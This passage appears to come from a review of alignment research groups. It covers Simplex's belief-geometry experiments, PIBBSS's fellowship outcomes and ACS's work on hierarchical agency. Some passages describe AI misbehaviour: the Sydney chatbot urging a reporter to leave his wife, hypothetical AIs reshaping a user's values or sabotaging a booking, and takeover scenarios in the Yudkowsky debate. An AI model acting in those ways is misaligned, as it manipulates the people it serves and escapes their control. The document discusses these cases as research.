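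Simplex has suggested thinking of a model's personas as sources too, so that the tone of a prompt shifts the model's belief about who is writing. This would matter for safety because a dangerous persona could then be a region of belief space that a prompt leads into. The coin experiments do not test this idea. The paper also covers only prompts of a kind that the training data contained. Much of the interest in in-context learning comes from models' apparent ability to handle tasks that were not in their training data. Riechers and colleagues say that this ability may depend on the architecture, whereas the improvement they derived does not.

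### Beliefs that are not lists of probabilities

A hidden Markov model is in exactly one of its states at any time, and a belief about which one is a list of probabilities. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) asked what a network does when no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states could have generated its data.

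One of their processes, the Bloch Walk, emits one of four symbols at each step. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, is enough to generate it. An ordinary bit has two definite states, 0 and 1, which don't overlap. The definite states of a qubit form the surface of a sphere, and neighbouring states overlap. For the Bloch Walk, an observer's beliefs about the qubit lie on a disc, a flat slice through that sphere. A hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to generate the Bloch Walk, roughly because its possible beliefs form a shape with one corner for each definite state, and a shape with finitely many corners can't be a disc.

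No finite quantum system can generate a second process, called Moon, but a simple rule can. The rule keeps a vector of three numbers and, for each symbol, multiplies it by the fixed matrix for that symbol. The numbers only have to give valid probabilities for the symbols at every step, and are not themselves probabilities of being in three states. Physicists call such generators post-quantum because they relax some assumptions of quantum theory and correspond to no known physics.

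The network involves no quantum effects. A point on a disc is two ordinary numbers, which a computer can easily store. The "classical" systems that the networks outdo are those with a finite list of mutually exclusive states, and a neural network's activations are not restricted to such a list.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three types of recurrent network on these processes and repeated the regression from the 2024 experiment. The disc and the moon-shaped curve of beliefs both appeared, while networks with random weights gave poor fits. The angles between pairs of recovered beliefs also agreed almost perfectly with those of the small non-classical generators (R² between 0.99 and 1.00). When the researchers fitted the same activations to a classical approximation that stores the last three symbols, R² dropped to between 0.36 and 0.56. This rules out only that approximation.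 Many others are possible, and a network could in principle use one that nobody has tried.

A few numbers may replace a large set of classical states if the beliefs do not have to be probabilities over separate states. This helps with the original theory's shortage of dimensions.

### Separate beliefs about separate parts

A more direct solution is to divide the world into parts. Two sources with three hidden states each have nine possible combinations, so a joint belief needs eight numbers, and the ninth follows because the probabilities sum to one. If the sources are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities of its two states, so four numbers are enough, two for each source. The saving grows quickly with the number of sources.

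In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this with five sources running in parallel: three versions of Mess3 and two Bloch Walks. At every step, they combined the five symbols into one of 432 tokens, so the data did not explicitly show how many sources there were. A joint belief about all five sources varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs vary in only 10. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Larger networks, which had ample room for a joint representation, gave similar results.

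The researchers also added dependencies that made separate beliefs inaccurate. The networks still learned separate beliefs first, losing some accuracy, and only gradually used more dimensions as training continued. This is encouraging for interpretability because, if networks tend to learn compact, separate parts even when the data do not quite divide that way, researchers may be able to study one part of a large model at a time.

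The design shares a weakness with the original Mess3 experiment. As Shai and colleagues point out, a belief about any one of these sources corresponds exactly to a forecast of that source's next symbol. The experiment therefore shows how a network arranges information about several sources, but it adds little evidence that networks keep distinctions that matter only later.

In 2024, nobody had shown that a network uses the beliefs found in its activations. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues tested this in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026). Ehrlich works at XOR Labs in London, but two of the four authors also worked on Simplex's paper about separate sources. The team trained transformers on the joint output of two simulated agents, each of which responded to what the other had just done. The network kept its belief about each agent in a separate part of the residual stream. The team then replaced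 its belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced, and left its belief about the other unchanged. In the main experiment, the network's forecasts changed to fit the new history and were nearly as accurate as its normal forecasts, which showed that it used these beliefs to predict. The intervention did not work for every process they tried.

Filan had objected that computational mechanics describes an observer who watches without acting. The agents in this experiment do act on each other, but the transformer that learns from them still only observes. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any two interleaved streams of symbols can be described as two agents reacting to each other, so a good fit is no evidence that two agents exist. They found that the separation can break down if the training data record the agents' behaviour too coarsely, which is a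 worry for natural language because it is a very coarse record of whatever produced it.

### Looking for triangles in Gemma

All these experiments used data whose hidden structure the researchers had built. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, April 2026) looked for the same shapes in Gemma-2-9B, an openly available Google language model with about nine billion parameters. Levinson is an independent researcher, and Simplex paid for a scholarship and computing time.

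He had no matrices for English, so he could not calculate any beliefs in advance. He started instead from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of auxiliary network Shai had hoped to test on Mess3. It rewrites the activations as a sum of directions, called features, and is trained to keep the sum accurate while using only a few features at a time. Google DeepMind had trained the autoencoder he used for layer 20 of Gemma. It has 16,384 features, of which about 68 are active for a typical token.

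Simplex has criticised the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that a network with enough room would give every feature its own direction at right angles to the others, whereas the beliefs in Mess3 are crowded into one triangle. Levinson therefore sorted the features into groups whose directions lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace. He then fitted each group with another network, which describes every data point as a mixture of a few extreme points. If three extreme points fitted best, the group formed a triangle. Thirteen groups passed this screening, eleven with three corners and two with four. When he grouped features at random for comparison, three groups passed.

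A triangle alone is weak evidence of a belief state, because three unrelated features, each active in different contexts, can form the corners even if positions between them mean nothing. In a real belief state, those positions carry information, so a 60/40 mix of two possibilities should lead to different predictions from certainty about either. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted Gemma's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. He ran the test separately for points near the corners and points in the interior.

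In a separate test, he pushed Gemma's activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched the corner's description. The test included only groups whose descriptions were recognisable enough.

| Test | 13 candidate groups | 3 random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Position beats best single feature, near corners | 3 pass | 0 pass |
| Position beats best single feature, interior | 4 pass | 0 pass |
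| Passes at least one of the two | 5 | 0 |
| Fails both | 8 | 3 |
| Steering score (1 is perfect) | 0.118 to 0.419, 8 groups tested | 0.150 to 0.358 |

Levinson calls the contrast between five passes and none among the random groups his central result. (One caption in the paper mentions a random group that passed, but the figures below it show none.) Three random groups are very few for this comparison. If the five passes had fallen by chance among all sixteen groups, all three random ones would have failed about 29 per cent of the time. The test also favours the triangle, because a position in a triangle consists of two numbers, while a single feature supplies only one. Levinson guarded against overfitting by testing on held-out data, but two numbers may contain more information than one without being a belief. Comparing the triangle with the best pair of features would have been fairer.

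Only one group did well in both kinds of test. Its three corners seem to correspond to third-person description, first-person expression and second-person address. It had the highest steering score, 0.419, and the position test succeeded near its corners, but in the interior position predicted nothing and the best single feature did better. The judging model could not recognise the second-person corner even in text that Levinson had not altered, so the evidence that steering works comes from the line between the other two corners. An ordinary feature also looks like a line between two extremes, which is why Levinson had excluded two-cornered shapes from his search.

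The 26-feature group with the strongest predictions passed both position tests convincingly, but nobody can say what its corners mean, and it did not qualify for steering. Levinson acknowledges that it may simply combine several distinctions.

The search could also have missed real belief states in Gemma. When he tried the method on a small network trained on five known sources, it found all five, but for one of them the recovered group explained only 31 per cent of the variation in the true beliefs. He also examined only one layer of one model, which is small compared with the commercial systems of 2026.

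In July 2025, Simplex said it was working towards applications to large language models, but its February 2026 paper on separate sources still used synthetic data. The theory has become considerably stronger since 2024. It now accounts for much of what attention does in a small network, offers a way to fit many beliefs into limited space, and has support from an experiment in which changing a belief changed the predictions. The evidence from real language is limited to a handful of suggestive groups in Gemma. As a next step, Levinson proposes building collections of ordinary text in which the hidden variable is known, so that researchers can compare a model's supposed beliefs with the right answer, as they could with Mess3.

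## PIBBSS: recruiting researchers from other sciences

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) in 2021 to encourage moves like Shai's, from neuroscience to AI alignment. Its founding idea is that intelligent behaviour already exists in organisms, brains, markets and states, so the people who study these may know things alignment researchers need.

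Alignment researchers want to know how AI systems far more capable than today's will behave, but they can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet. But some of the behaviour that worries them already occurs elsewhere. Animals pursue goals under changing conditions, and institutions can resist the people who try to reform them. The argument is that if such behaviour has the same cause in an AI system as in an animal or an institution, what biologists or political scientists have learned about it should apply to AI too.

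Alignment researchers were already borrowing in this way. They often compare training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants but produced people who want many other things and use contraception. Training might likewise reward one goal and produce a system that pursues another. But few alignment researchers have time to master evolutionary biology, and most biologists have no reason to learn about alignment. PIBBSS proposed pairing an alignment researcher with a biologist to work on the same problem for a summer.

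Kulveit suggested one of the early project ideas. Ecosystems with plenty of energy, such as tropical rainforests, have many species, and many organisms there get food in fairly simple ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, and several of them find food more flexibly and intelligently. Kulveit wanted to know whether this pattern holds widely, and whether ecologists' models could help predict if cheap computing power will favour many specialised AI services over a few general agents.

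The same example could also mislead. Perhaps simple foragers do well in a rainforest because food is easy to find there and a large brain isn't worth feeding. If so, we may learn little about software from the pattern, since a company that has paid to train a general model can copy it freely. Trained networks differ from organisms in many such ways, and any of these differences could make an analogy fail. A few differences help researchers who borrow from biology. For example, anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, while neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of an animal's neurons.

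PIBBSS knew about this danger from the beginning. In its December 2022 reflections on the first fellowship, it said it was sceptical of interdisciplinary research for its own sake and stressed the need to watch for differences between natural systems and AI. It also intended alignment researchers to propose the projects, so that every comparison would interest at least one person who knew the problem. This was a sensible filter, though mentors are likely to be less critical of comparisons they suggested themselves.

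### How the fellowship works

PIBBSS received 121 applications for its first fellowship, in 2022. It gave about 60 applicants a work task and interviewed about 40. The final group had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five of the fellows were philosophers, four came from neuroscience, and four came from physics or complex systems. The rest included biologists, economists and a chemist. Six fellows knew almost nothing about AI risk beforehand, ten had heard of it but not followed the technical discussion, and four had some technical background in it. Fellows could join a six-week reading group before their twelve weeks of research, and they met with mentors and guests at two retreats.

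| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Place | Monthly stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 20 | 14 | Anywhere, with an optional stay in Prague | $3,000 |
| Summer 2023 | 18 | 11 | Remote, then six weeks in Prague | – |
| Summer 2024 | 12 | – | London | – |
| Summer 2026 | – | – | London | $4,000 plus housing support |
| Winter 2026–27 | About 20 planned | – | Cape Town | $3,000 plus housing |

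Ammann ran the second fellowship with Dušan Nešić, PIBBSS's head of operations. *Retrospective* describes three changes to the format. The organisers housed all the fellows in Prague for the second half of the summer, asked each for written reports at the start, middle and end, and finished with a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. A handful of fellows worked without a mentor, which the organisers allowed only if they were excited about the project and confident that the fellow could work alone. They thought this had essentially worked and saw it as a partial answer to the field's shortage of experienced mentors.

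In 2024 the fellowship moved to LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London, where the fellows spent all three months. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on that year lists twelve participants, including one part-time fellow and a journalist who was preparing to write about AI safety. The organisers dropped the closing retreat because of a tight budget, and later regretted it. LessWrong's *PIBBSS*, an index of posts about the organisation, records that they announced a separate track on cooperative AI for the 2025 fellowship, which is not in the table.

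### What PIBBSS thought had worked

The organisers judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows in 2022 had made interesting progress on promising research. They also believed that the fellowship had changed what 12 of the fellows knew or did, mostly because these fellows had previously had little or no contact with the field. Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey. Eight of them said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would have done instead, and six of those eight said it was better.

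PIBBSS's main criticism of its own programme was that too little of the progress had been written up for others to read by the end of the summer. The organisers suspected that academic careers were partly to blame, since fellows often aimed for a full paper when a forum post would have reached critics sooner. A reader who asked why the post praised several projects without linking to them was told that many teams hadn't published yet. Some were waiting for results to mature, some had sent manuscripts to academic venues, some worried that their findings could be dangerous, and some had written only for their mentor. The organisers also regretted attracting so few people from law, political theory and institutional economics.

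The more serious failure concerned the founding idea. The organisers compared how well projects had gone in different subjects. About half of all projects dealt with agent foundations, complex systems or the nature of minds, and roughly half of these gained momentum. The organisers attributed this to shared vocabulary. A philosopher who studies decision theory already asks much the same questions as an alignment researcher who studies ideal agents, so there is little to translate. They added that such work helps safety only indirectly, by improving later research.

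Five other fellows tried to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology, cognitive science and statistical physics to systems built with current machine learning. Their results were less consistent, and their mentors were noticeably less enthusiastic afterwards. PIBBSS concluded that such transfers often need a new set of concepts before anyone can tell which part of evolutionary theory, for example, corresponds to which part of training. The successful projects were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but this group struggled most, and its work most directly tested whether the analogies carry over to trained networks.

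The 2023 cohort did better at producing written work. The average fellow had about three more years of research experience than in 2022, and only one of the 18 projects on the published list is marked as having no written work. Applying methods from other sciences to AI remained difficult. One fellow told Nora and Dusan that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some may not be useful for studying networks. The fellow still thought that one of these methods, which treats the activity of many neurons as a shape in space, belonged among the tools of interpretability. Simplex does something similar with belief states.

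By 2024 more of the projects studied present-day AI systems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, examined the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a network and found that they tend to appear together in heavily skewed patterns instead of independently. PIBBSS said his scientific background brought methodological rigour to the project. Clarke drew on his experience analysing complicated data, not on a likeness between networks and living tissue. That kind of experience may transfer to AI research more easily than any particular theory.

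Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes that year gave them at least seven out of ten. One described a fellow's results as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", which is respectable but not enough to justify the programme by itself. The organisers wanted more diverse projects for 2025, more technical help for experiments and more support after the fellowship ended. In a comment on a PIBBSS funding application, Ryan Kidd warned that drifting towards mainstream interpretability would be a mistake.

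### Law, ants and unwritten rules

In 2023, Gabriel Weil, a fellow and assistant professor of law, worked on tort law, the rules that make people pay for harm they cause. His paper deals with uninsurable risks, meaning harms so large that no company could pay for them and there might be no court left to award damages.

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system with a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But a company worth $100 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and it has far too little reason to be careful. Weil proposes strict liability, which makes a developer pay even if nobody can prove carelessness, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. If such an accident had a one in ten chance, a $10 billion penalty would bring the company's expected cost up to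 the full $1 billion. The weak point is that a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

PIBBSS counts this paper among its successes, citing favourable reactions within AI safety and coverage by Vox. Weil later joined PIBBSS's board. Press coverage shows that people noticed the proposal, but adoption by a court or legislature would be stronger evidence of success. The project also avoids the problem of analogy, because tort law already applies to companies, including AI developers. It supports the case for recruiting lawyers, but it doesn't show that the study of natural intelligence can explain artificial intelligence.

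Matthew Lutz relied much more on analogy. He had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants, which can do things as a colony that no single ant could do. He wanted to know whether groups of language models might similarly develop abilities that a single, more powerful model would lack, and what dangers could follow. He ran a range of experiments on this, but Nora and Dusan's summary doesn't include any results. When PIBBSS later listed its most notable publications for donors, Lutz's work wasn't among them. The analogy with ants led to a good question, since evaluators often test models one at a time, but answering it requires experiments on language models.

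Ninell Oldenburg borrowed from the study of social norms. She and Tan Zhi-Xuan built a simulated world in which newcomers assume that the other inhabitants share a set of rules but don't know what the rules are. The newcomers infer the rules by Bayesian updating on what others do and avoid doing. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 50% chance of a rule against picking fruit on other people's land. If people leave such fruit alone nine times in ten where the rule exists, and four times in ten where it doesn't, seeing one person pass it by raises the probability of the rule from 0.5 to 0.69. Two more such observations raise it to 0.92. A newcomer who then follows the rule gives the next arrival further evidence for it, so the rule can survive without being written down.

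Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used the model to study property rules and payment for work that benefits everyone, and published a paper at AAMAS, a conference on systems with several interacting agents. Their work turned the idea from social science into an algorithm that other researchers can run and criticise, as PIBBSS had hoped. However, the agents rely on the assumption that shared rules exist and that most people obey them. The simulation can show what follows from that assumption, but a language model trained in the usual way might not make the same assumption.

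### How the affiliate programme helped to start Simplex

PIBBSS fellows have only three months to learn a new field and finish a project in it. In October 2023, PIBBSS advertised a longer programme for researchers who could already work independently. Affiliates would receive $5,000 a month for six months, with a possible extension to twelve or more, and would write quarterly reports and attend retreats. Unlike many fellows, they needed to start with a good understanding of AI risk and their own research direction. The organisers expected to hire two to six people at first. They said that one outcome they would count as success was an affiliate founding a new research group.

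The first affiliates started in January 2024, and Shai was an affiliate that year. He came from a research post at Stanford and needed help with the engineering for machine-learning experiments. Lucas Teixeira, who worked for PIBBSS and had been a research engineer at the AI company Conjecture, provided some of that help. PIBBSS says its support significantly improved the quality and speed of Shai's experiments. In March, PIBBSS held a five-day workshop for people working on AI safety and the physics of information. Shai published his first post on the belief-state fractal in April, and he and Riechers founded Simplex the same year.

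Gietelink Oldenziel, who worked at Timaeus and also joined PIBBSS's board, brought Riechers into the field, so the two organisations can share the credit. Shai called PIBBSS "probably my best research experience so far", but he might have found another employer or funder and founded Simplex without it. Still, the affiliate programme paid him when he had no published result on transformers, and his first appeared within four months of the programme's launch. This makes Simplex the strongest single piece of evidence for PIBBSS's approach. However, the group came from longer support for a scientist with his own idea, not from the summer programme that matches newcomers with mentors.

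### A new name and more mathematics

Ammann left the directorship in spring 2024 for a post at ARIA, a British government research agency, and Teixeira and Nešić took over. By then, PIBBSS had started to put more effort into research directions that its own staff found promising, as it explained when hiring that April. Its leaders compared AI development to the early days of bridge building, when engineers worked by trial and error and many bridges fell. They wanted a science that could predict what an AI system would do, as engineers can now predict how much weight a bridge will carry.

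By the start of 2026 the organisation was calling itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt for short, though it kept the old name for the fellowship. The London cohort ran from June to September 2026. Kosoy, who leads CORAL, was one of the mentors. Applicants for the Cape Town cohort, due to start in November, had to send a CV and a personal statement and go through several rounds of interviews. They didn't need to propose a project, because PIBBSS uses the interviews to develop one and to find a suitable mentor.

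Several of the newer programmes are mainly for mathematicians and physicists. One was a residency with Iliad, an organisation that recruits people from mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science into alignment. According to an unofficial copy of PrincInt's home page, *Connecting scientists with an AI safety use-inspiration*, the residency was a six-week programme in London with a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on experience. PIBBSS aimed it mostly at doctoral and postdoctoral researchers but accepted applications from anyone with comparable experience.

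After this pilot, Iliad replaced the residency with two programmes, according to its *Announcement*. The Iliad Intensive is a month of teaching, offered in April, June and August 2026, with travel and housing paid for. Its subjects include learning theory, interpretability, agent foundations and ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The Iliad Fellowship gives researchers three months with a mentor, and those who do well in the Intensive may go on to it. Iliad ran the summer 2026 fellowship with PrincInt. Splitting teaching from research is a reasonable answer to a problem PIBBSS found in 2022, that it hadn't taught its fellows enough machine learning for their projects.

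PrincInt has also planned two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. They pay between 70,000 and 90,000 Canadian dollars a year, and selection was due to begin in February 2026. One suggested topic is the renormalisation group, which physicists use to work out how a system's description changes when they ignore its finer details. Another is data attribution, which means trying to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. The posts depend on funding and are open to candidates with doctorates in mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science or neuroscience, according to the Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI*.

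Ecologists and political theorists can still apply for the main fellowship, but not for these longer posts. The organisers had already noticed in 2023 that most fellows studied natural systems and few studied societies. This concentration makes sense if mathematical theories carry over to neural networks more easily than biological or social ones. But it preserves less of the original idea, since many physicists already study neural networks without help from PIBBSS.

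### What the alumni figures can show

PIBBSS says that more than 73 alumni have gone on to roles in government, AI safety laboratories, academia and independent research, but it isn't clear out of how many. The first three cohorts had 50 fellows in total. If the 2025 cohort had about twenty, roughly 73 people would have finished a fellowship by the end of that year, and the figure would simply be a count of participants.

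The list of destinations is also generous, because it includes jobs that fellows already had. Weil was already an assistant professor when he became a fellow, and so was Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who took part in 2024. Both would count as alumni in academia even if they had never thought about AI again. A count of job titles also doesn't show that both changed their research, Weil towards AI liability and Liokumovich towards the mathematics of neural networks.

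Even a complete list of fellows' careers wouldn't show what the fellowship had caused, because PIBBSS picks people who are talented and already interested in AI safety, and some of them would have entered the field anyway. Personal impressions have the same problem. Gavin Leech, who disclosed that he had helped with admissions, commented under PIBBSS's funding application that impressive newcomers to AI safety quite often turn out to have come through the programme. But he would be much less likely to meet the fellows who left the field, or to hear about good applicants who were rejected and went on to do something equally useful.

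The rejected applicants would make a better comparison. In 2022, about 20 people reached the interviews but didn't become fellows. PIBBSS could ask them and the fellows what they were working on two or three years later. The fellows would still have been stronger candidates on average, so the fairest comparison would be between the fellows who were barely accepted and the applicants who were barely rejected.

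One year's cohort would be too small to show much. If 12 of 20 fellows were working on AI safety, compared with 8 of 20 rejected interviewees, chance could easily explain the gap. A gap between 30 of 50 and 20 of 50 would be harder to attribute to chance. The 2022 to 2024 cohorts together contain enough fellows for a comparison of that size, but PIBBSS would also need to have kept records of the people it turned down.

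PIBBSS could object that average outcomes are the wrong measure, because it hopes for a few very large successes. In their 2022 reflections, the organisers already suspected that much of the value would come from attracting a few exceptional researchers. On that view, Simplex might justify the whole programme even if most fellows returned to their old careers. The argument is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to recognise, since the next cohort might always include such a researcher. It would be more convincing if the organisers said in advance how many such successes they expected and by when. They could also report whether researchers outside their network use the results, which would be more useful to a donor than the number of alumni with jobs.

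## ACS in Prague: agents made of agents, and gradual disempowerment

PIBBSS usually brings in scientists for a summer, while ACS offers researchers with similar interests a longer stay at a university. Before Kulveit co-founded ACS, he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he modelled the spread of Covid and advised several governments during the pandemic, according to MATS.

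He and Gavenčiak combined a university group with a non-profit for several reasons. They thought the online alignment community underrated how much talent universities have. They also wanted academic critics who would hold them to good norms, though they called some academic incentives dysfunctional. A university group can supervise master's and doctoral theses, and a young researcher who hopes for an academic career gives up less by joining one than by working independently. The non-profit gives ACS more flexibility and resources.

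### More than one boundary

Kulveit and Gavenčiak started from what they called an alignment interface, the boundary between two systems with different goals. Such interfaces exist between a developer and its AI, a company and the government that regulates it, and a government and its citizens. Alignment researchers usually study one interface and set the rest aside. Some hope, for example, to align the first very powerful AI with its makers and then let it solve political problems.

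ACS's founders expected the problems at different interfaces to affect one another strongly. Suppose a company builds an AI that does exactly what the company wants and is very good at predicting and persuading people. The company has solved its own alignment problem, but it can use the AI to predict and persuade voters, which makes it harder for citizens to keep their government aligned with them.

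The founders also wanted to study ecosystems of AI systems in which no single system is strong enough to take over the rest. Harmful patterns could emerge in such ecosystems without anyone designing them, and then sustain themselves. This idea draws partly on Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI might arrive as a collection of services, and on Andrew Critch and David Krueger's work on how many people and many AIs might get along.

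### Vertical game theory

A company acts only through its employees, who have their own goals, yet it can pursue goals that few of them share. Hierarchical agency is the relation between an agent and the smaller agents that make it up. Game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation, deals almost entirely with agents at the same level, such as two companies or two states. ACS wanted a "vertical game theory" for the relation between a company and its employees.

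The founders gave two examples of what it should cover. When a movement turns its followers into cultists, the movement gets better at pursuing goals while the followers get worse at it. A team within a company may also compete with the company as a whole for the loyalty of the same employees. People can describe such conflicts in words, but they lack concepts as precise as those game theory provides for a conflict between two firms.

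In late 2024 Kulveit was still calling this theory a missing piece. He had given up on several drafts of an introduction, so for *Hierarchical Agency* he explained the idea to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and published the conversation. He doesn't have a full answer to when a group is an agent. In practice he uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which treats something as an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps you predict what it does. A corporation usually passes this test, while a crowd in a shopping centre does not. The larger agent doesn't have to be powerful, and one of Kulveit's examples is a university's Tea Appreciation Society.

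He set three requirements for the theory. It has to describe agents at every level with the same kind of mathematical object. It has to be rich enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels. And its objects have to represent beliefs and goals. Existing theories meet some of these:

| Theory | What it describes | Where it falls short for Kulveit |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Agents at the same level | Has little on an agent and its own parts |
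| Social choice theory | How individual preferences combine into a collective one | Works only upwards from individuals |
| Models of markets | Influence in both directions between a market and its traders | Allow too few kinds of interaction |
| Cartesian frames | An agent's possible actions in its environment | Represent actions better than beliefs or goals |

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, comes closest. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and reduces its errors by either changing its beliefs or acting to make the prediction come true. For example, someone who "predicts" being warm puts on a coat. Goals thus become a kind of belief, and the same mathematics might describe cells, people and groups. Kulveit discusses the theory at length in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024). According to *As One and Many* (2024), a group of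 active-inference agents can itself form a larger agent if it maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Kulveit also wants to describe how agents at different levels affect each other, for instance when a corporation tries to make its employees more loyal.

One reader responded to Kulveit with a small piece of mathematics. In this model, a choice shows intent if some belief and some utility function make it better than every alternative. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin. The first wants to match the second, but believes that the second will see through any fixed choice and do the opposite. Choosing heads or tails then has an expected utility of 0 and tossing the coin has ½, so tossing is clearly best. A similar story explains why the second player tosses a coin too. Now treat the pair as a single agent. If both toss, the four outcomes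 are equally likely, and the pair's expected utility is

¼ [U(HH) + U(HT) + U(TH) + U(TT)].

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the pair would do at least as well by picking the best outcome directly. No goal makes two coin tosses better than every alternative, so the pair has no collective intent. But if both players choose heads, the goal of getting two heads explains their choices. The reader called this model extremely simplistic and thought a full theory would need much more, including CORAL's method of reasoning with sets of probability distributions.

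Other readers doubted that the theory would be useful. One argued that the human mind is a poor example of an agent made of agents, and that this picture of the mind is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Another pointed out that in physics, large systems often follow different rules from their parts, which is a problem for a theory that describes every level in the same way. A third noted that economics and psychology manage with several partial theories. Kulveit replied to the third that alignment is different because researchers will have to specify how an AI's values may change, and a mathematical specification is more likely to hold up as the AI becomes more intelligent.

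Kulveit's most ambitious hope is to define kindness. Some people suppress their conflicting desires, while others look for an arrangement that every part of them can accept. Training may likewise leave an AI with conflicting tendencies, such as one to help its user and another to avoid harm, and Kulveit would like to say what would count as a fair settlement between them.

By late 2024, ACS had produced a clear statement of the problem and a list of requirements, but not the theory itself. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* lists the conversation with Claude among the main outputs of a wider area that also includes Richard Ngo's essay on a scale-free theory of agency. It estimates that 5 to 10 full-time equivalents work in the whole area. With so few people, two and a half years without a theorem is weak evidence about whether the theory is possible. But outsiders have had nothing to test,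 and the comparison with game theory remains a hope until they do.

### A principal whose parts disagree

The same idea applies within a single person. An AI's principal is whoever it is supposed to serve, and alignment researchers often assume that a principal has consistent goals. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) drop that assumption in *The self-unalignment problem*. They model a principal as a set of parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, along with some procedure that turns those goals into action.

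Suppose three parts rank three options as follows:

| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Under majority voting, A beats B because parts 1 and 3 prefer it, B beats C because parts 1 and 2 prefer it, and C beats A because parts 2 and 3 prefer it. Whichever option the AI picks, two of the three parts would prefer the same alternative. The instruction "do what the principal wants" therefore has no single answer.

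The AI could hold two votes in a row, but then the order decides the result. If A faces B first, A wins but then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins but then loses to A. If C faces A first, C wins but then loses to B. The AI can therefore produce any of the three results by choosing which vote to hold first, while still respecting every vote.

Asking how strongly each part feels doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose part 1 gives A, B and C scores of 10, 8 and 0, part 2 gives them 0, 2 and 1, and part 3 gives them 1, 0 and 2. The totals are 11, 10 and 3, so A wins. But parts 2 and 3 may care just as much as part 1 and use smaller numbers. If the AI rescales their scores to run from 0 to 10 too, the totals become 15, 18 and 15, and B wins. The AI also can't restrict itself to changes that no part objects to, because each option is some part's favourite.

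Kulveit and Hadshar argue that existing alignment proposals make such choices implicitly. An AI might follow whatever the person's internal procedure produces. If that person asks for help to be more productive, the AI could notice that friends, family and sport take up attention, and make the person care less about them. Or an AI might bypass the procedure and work out a better bargain among the person's parts. If a user asks it to book a holiday for a couple, it could conclude that the user would want to break up after years of reflection, and book somewhere horrible to bring that about. A large language model learns some mixture of the parts and the procedure from its data, and the result may depend more on the training process than on what the person wanted.

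Kulveit and Hadshar illustrate the point with Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that told a *New York Times* reporter it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Most people took this as a plain failure of alignment, but Kulveit and Hadshar point out that the reporter, who presumably wanted to stay married, also wanted a sensational story and got one. They argue that without an explicit account of whose wishes count, almost any behaviour can be described as aligned with somebody. They don't claim that Sydney was well aligned.

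A reader replied that he was comfortable with having several acceptable outcomes, since many of them are good and people need only a process they trust. Kulveit agreed that having more than one was not the problem, but he worried that developers would set up a process they didn't understand. He would have some trust in people who deliberated for thousands of years, but not in a series of language models that decided how to train their successors. This seems a fair reply, because people often settle disagreements with themselves without disaster, but the settlement isn't usually proposed by something much smarter than they are.

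### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that making one AI safe was far harder than anything else ACS had described and required different skills. For example, preventing a laboratory employee from selling its code to a foreign government is also a matter of life and death, but it teaches nobody how to build an AI that won't kill everyone. He suspected that people drew diagrams linking the technical problem to easier ones because nobody knew how to make progress on the technical problem itself.

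Kulveit traced the dispute to his expectation of continuity, meaning mostly gradual change, rather than answering point by point. He read Yudkowsky as dividing AI systems into weak ones that can't help with alignment and strong ones that kill you by default. If there is no sudden jump between the two, he argued, developers with good tools for inspecting and overseeing AI could notice trouble and slow down, and the rest of the world could fight back against a takeover. Politics would also become very strange long before the most dangerous systems existed, so nobody could treat it as fixed. He credited Yudkowsky's way of thinking with uncovering many deep problems but thought it much less useful for solving them.

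Two readers questioned whether continuity was the crux. One noted that Kulveit had combined several claims that could be true independently, including that progress will be slow and that an AI too weak to threaten humanity can still help a lot with alignment. The other shared Yudkowsky's reaction to ACS but didn't think that reaction depended on sudden jumps. Kulveit replied with some of the links he had in mind. He said that if progress is gradual, AI systems will do much of the alignment research inside companies and help institutions coordinate, and governments and the public will want a say in both.

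These links make it plausible that the interfaces affect one another, but they don't show that the other problems are about as hard as the one Yudkowsky cares about. Gradual change could just give people more time to fail at that one. Kulveit needed an example of a catastrophe that could happen even if developers solved Yudkowsky's problem, and he and five co-authors described one in 2025.

### Losing influence without a takeover

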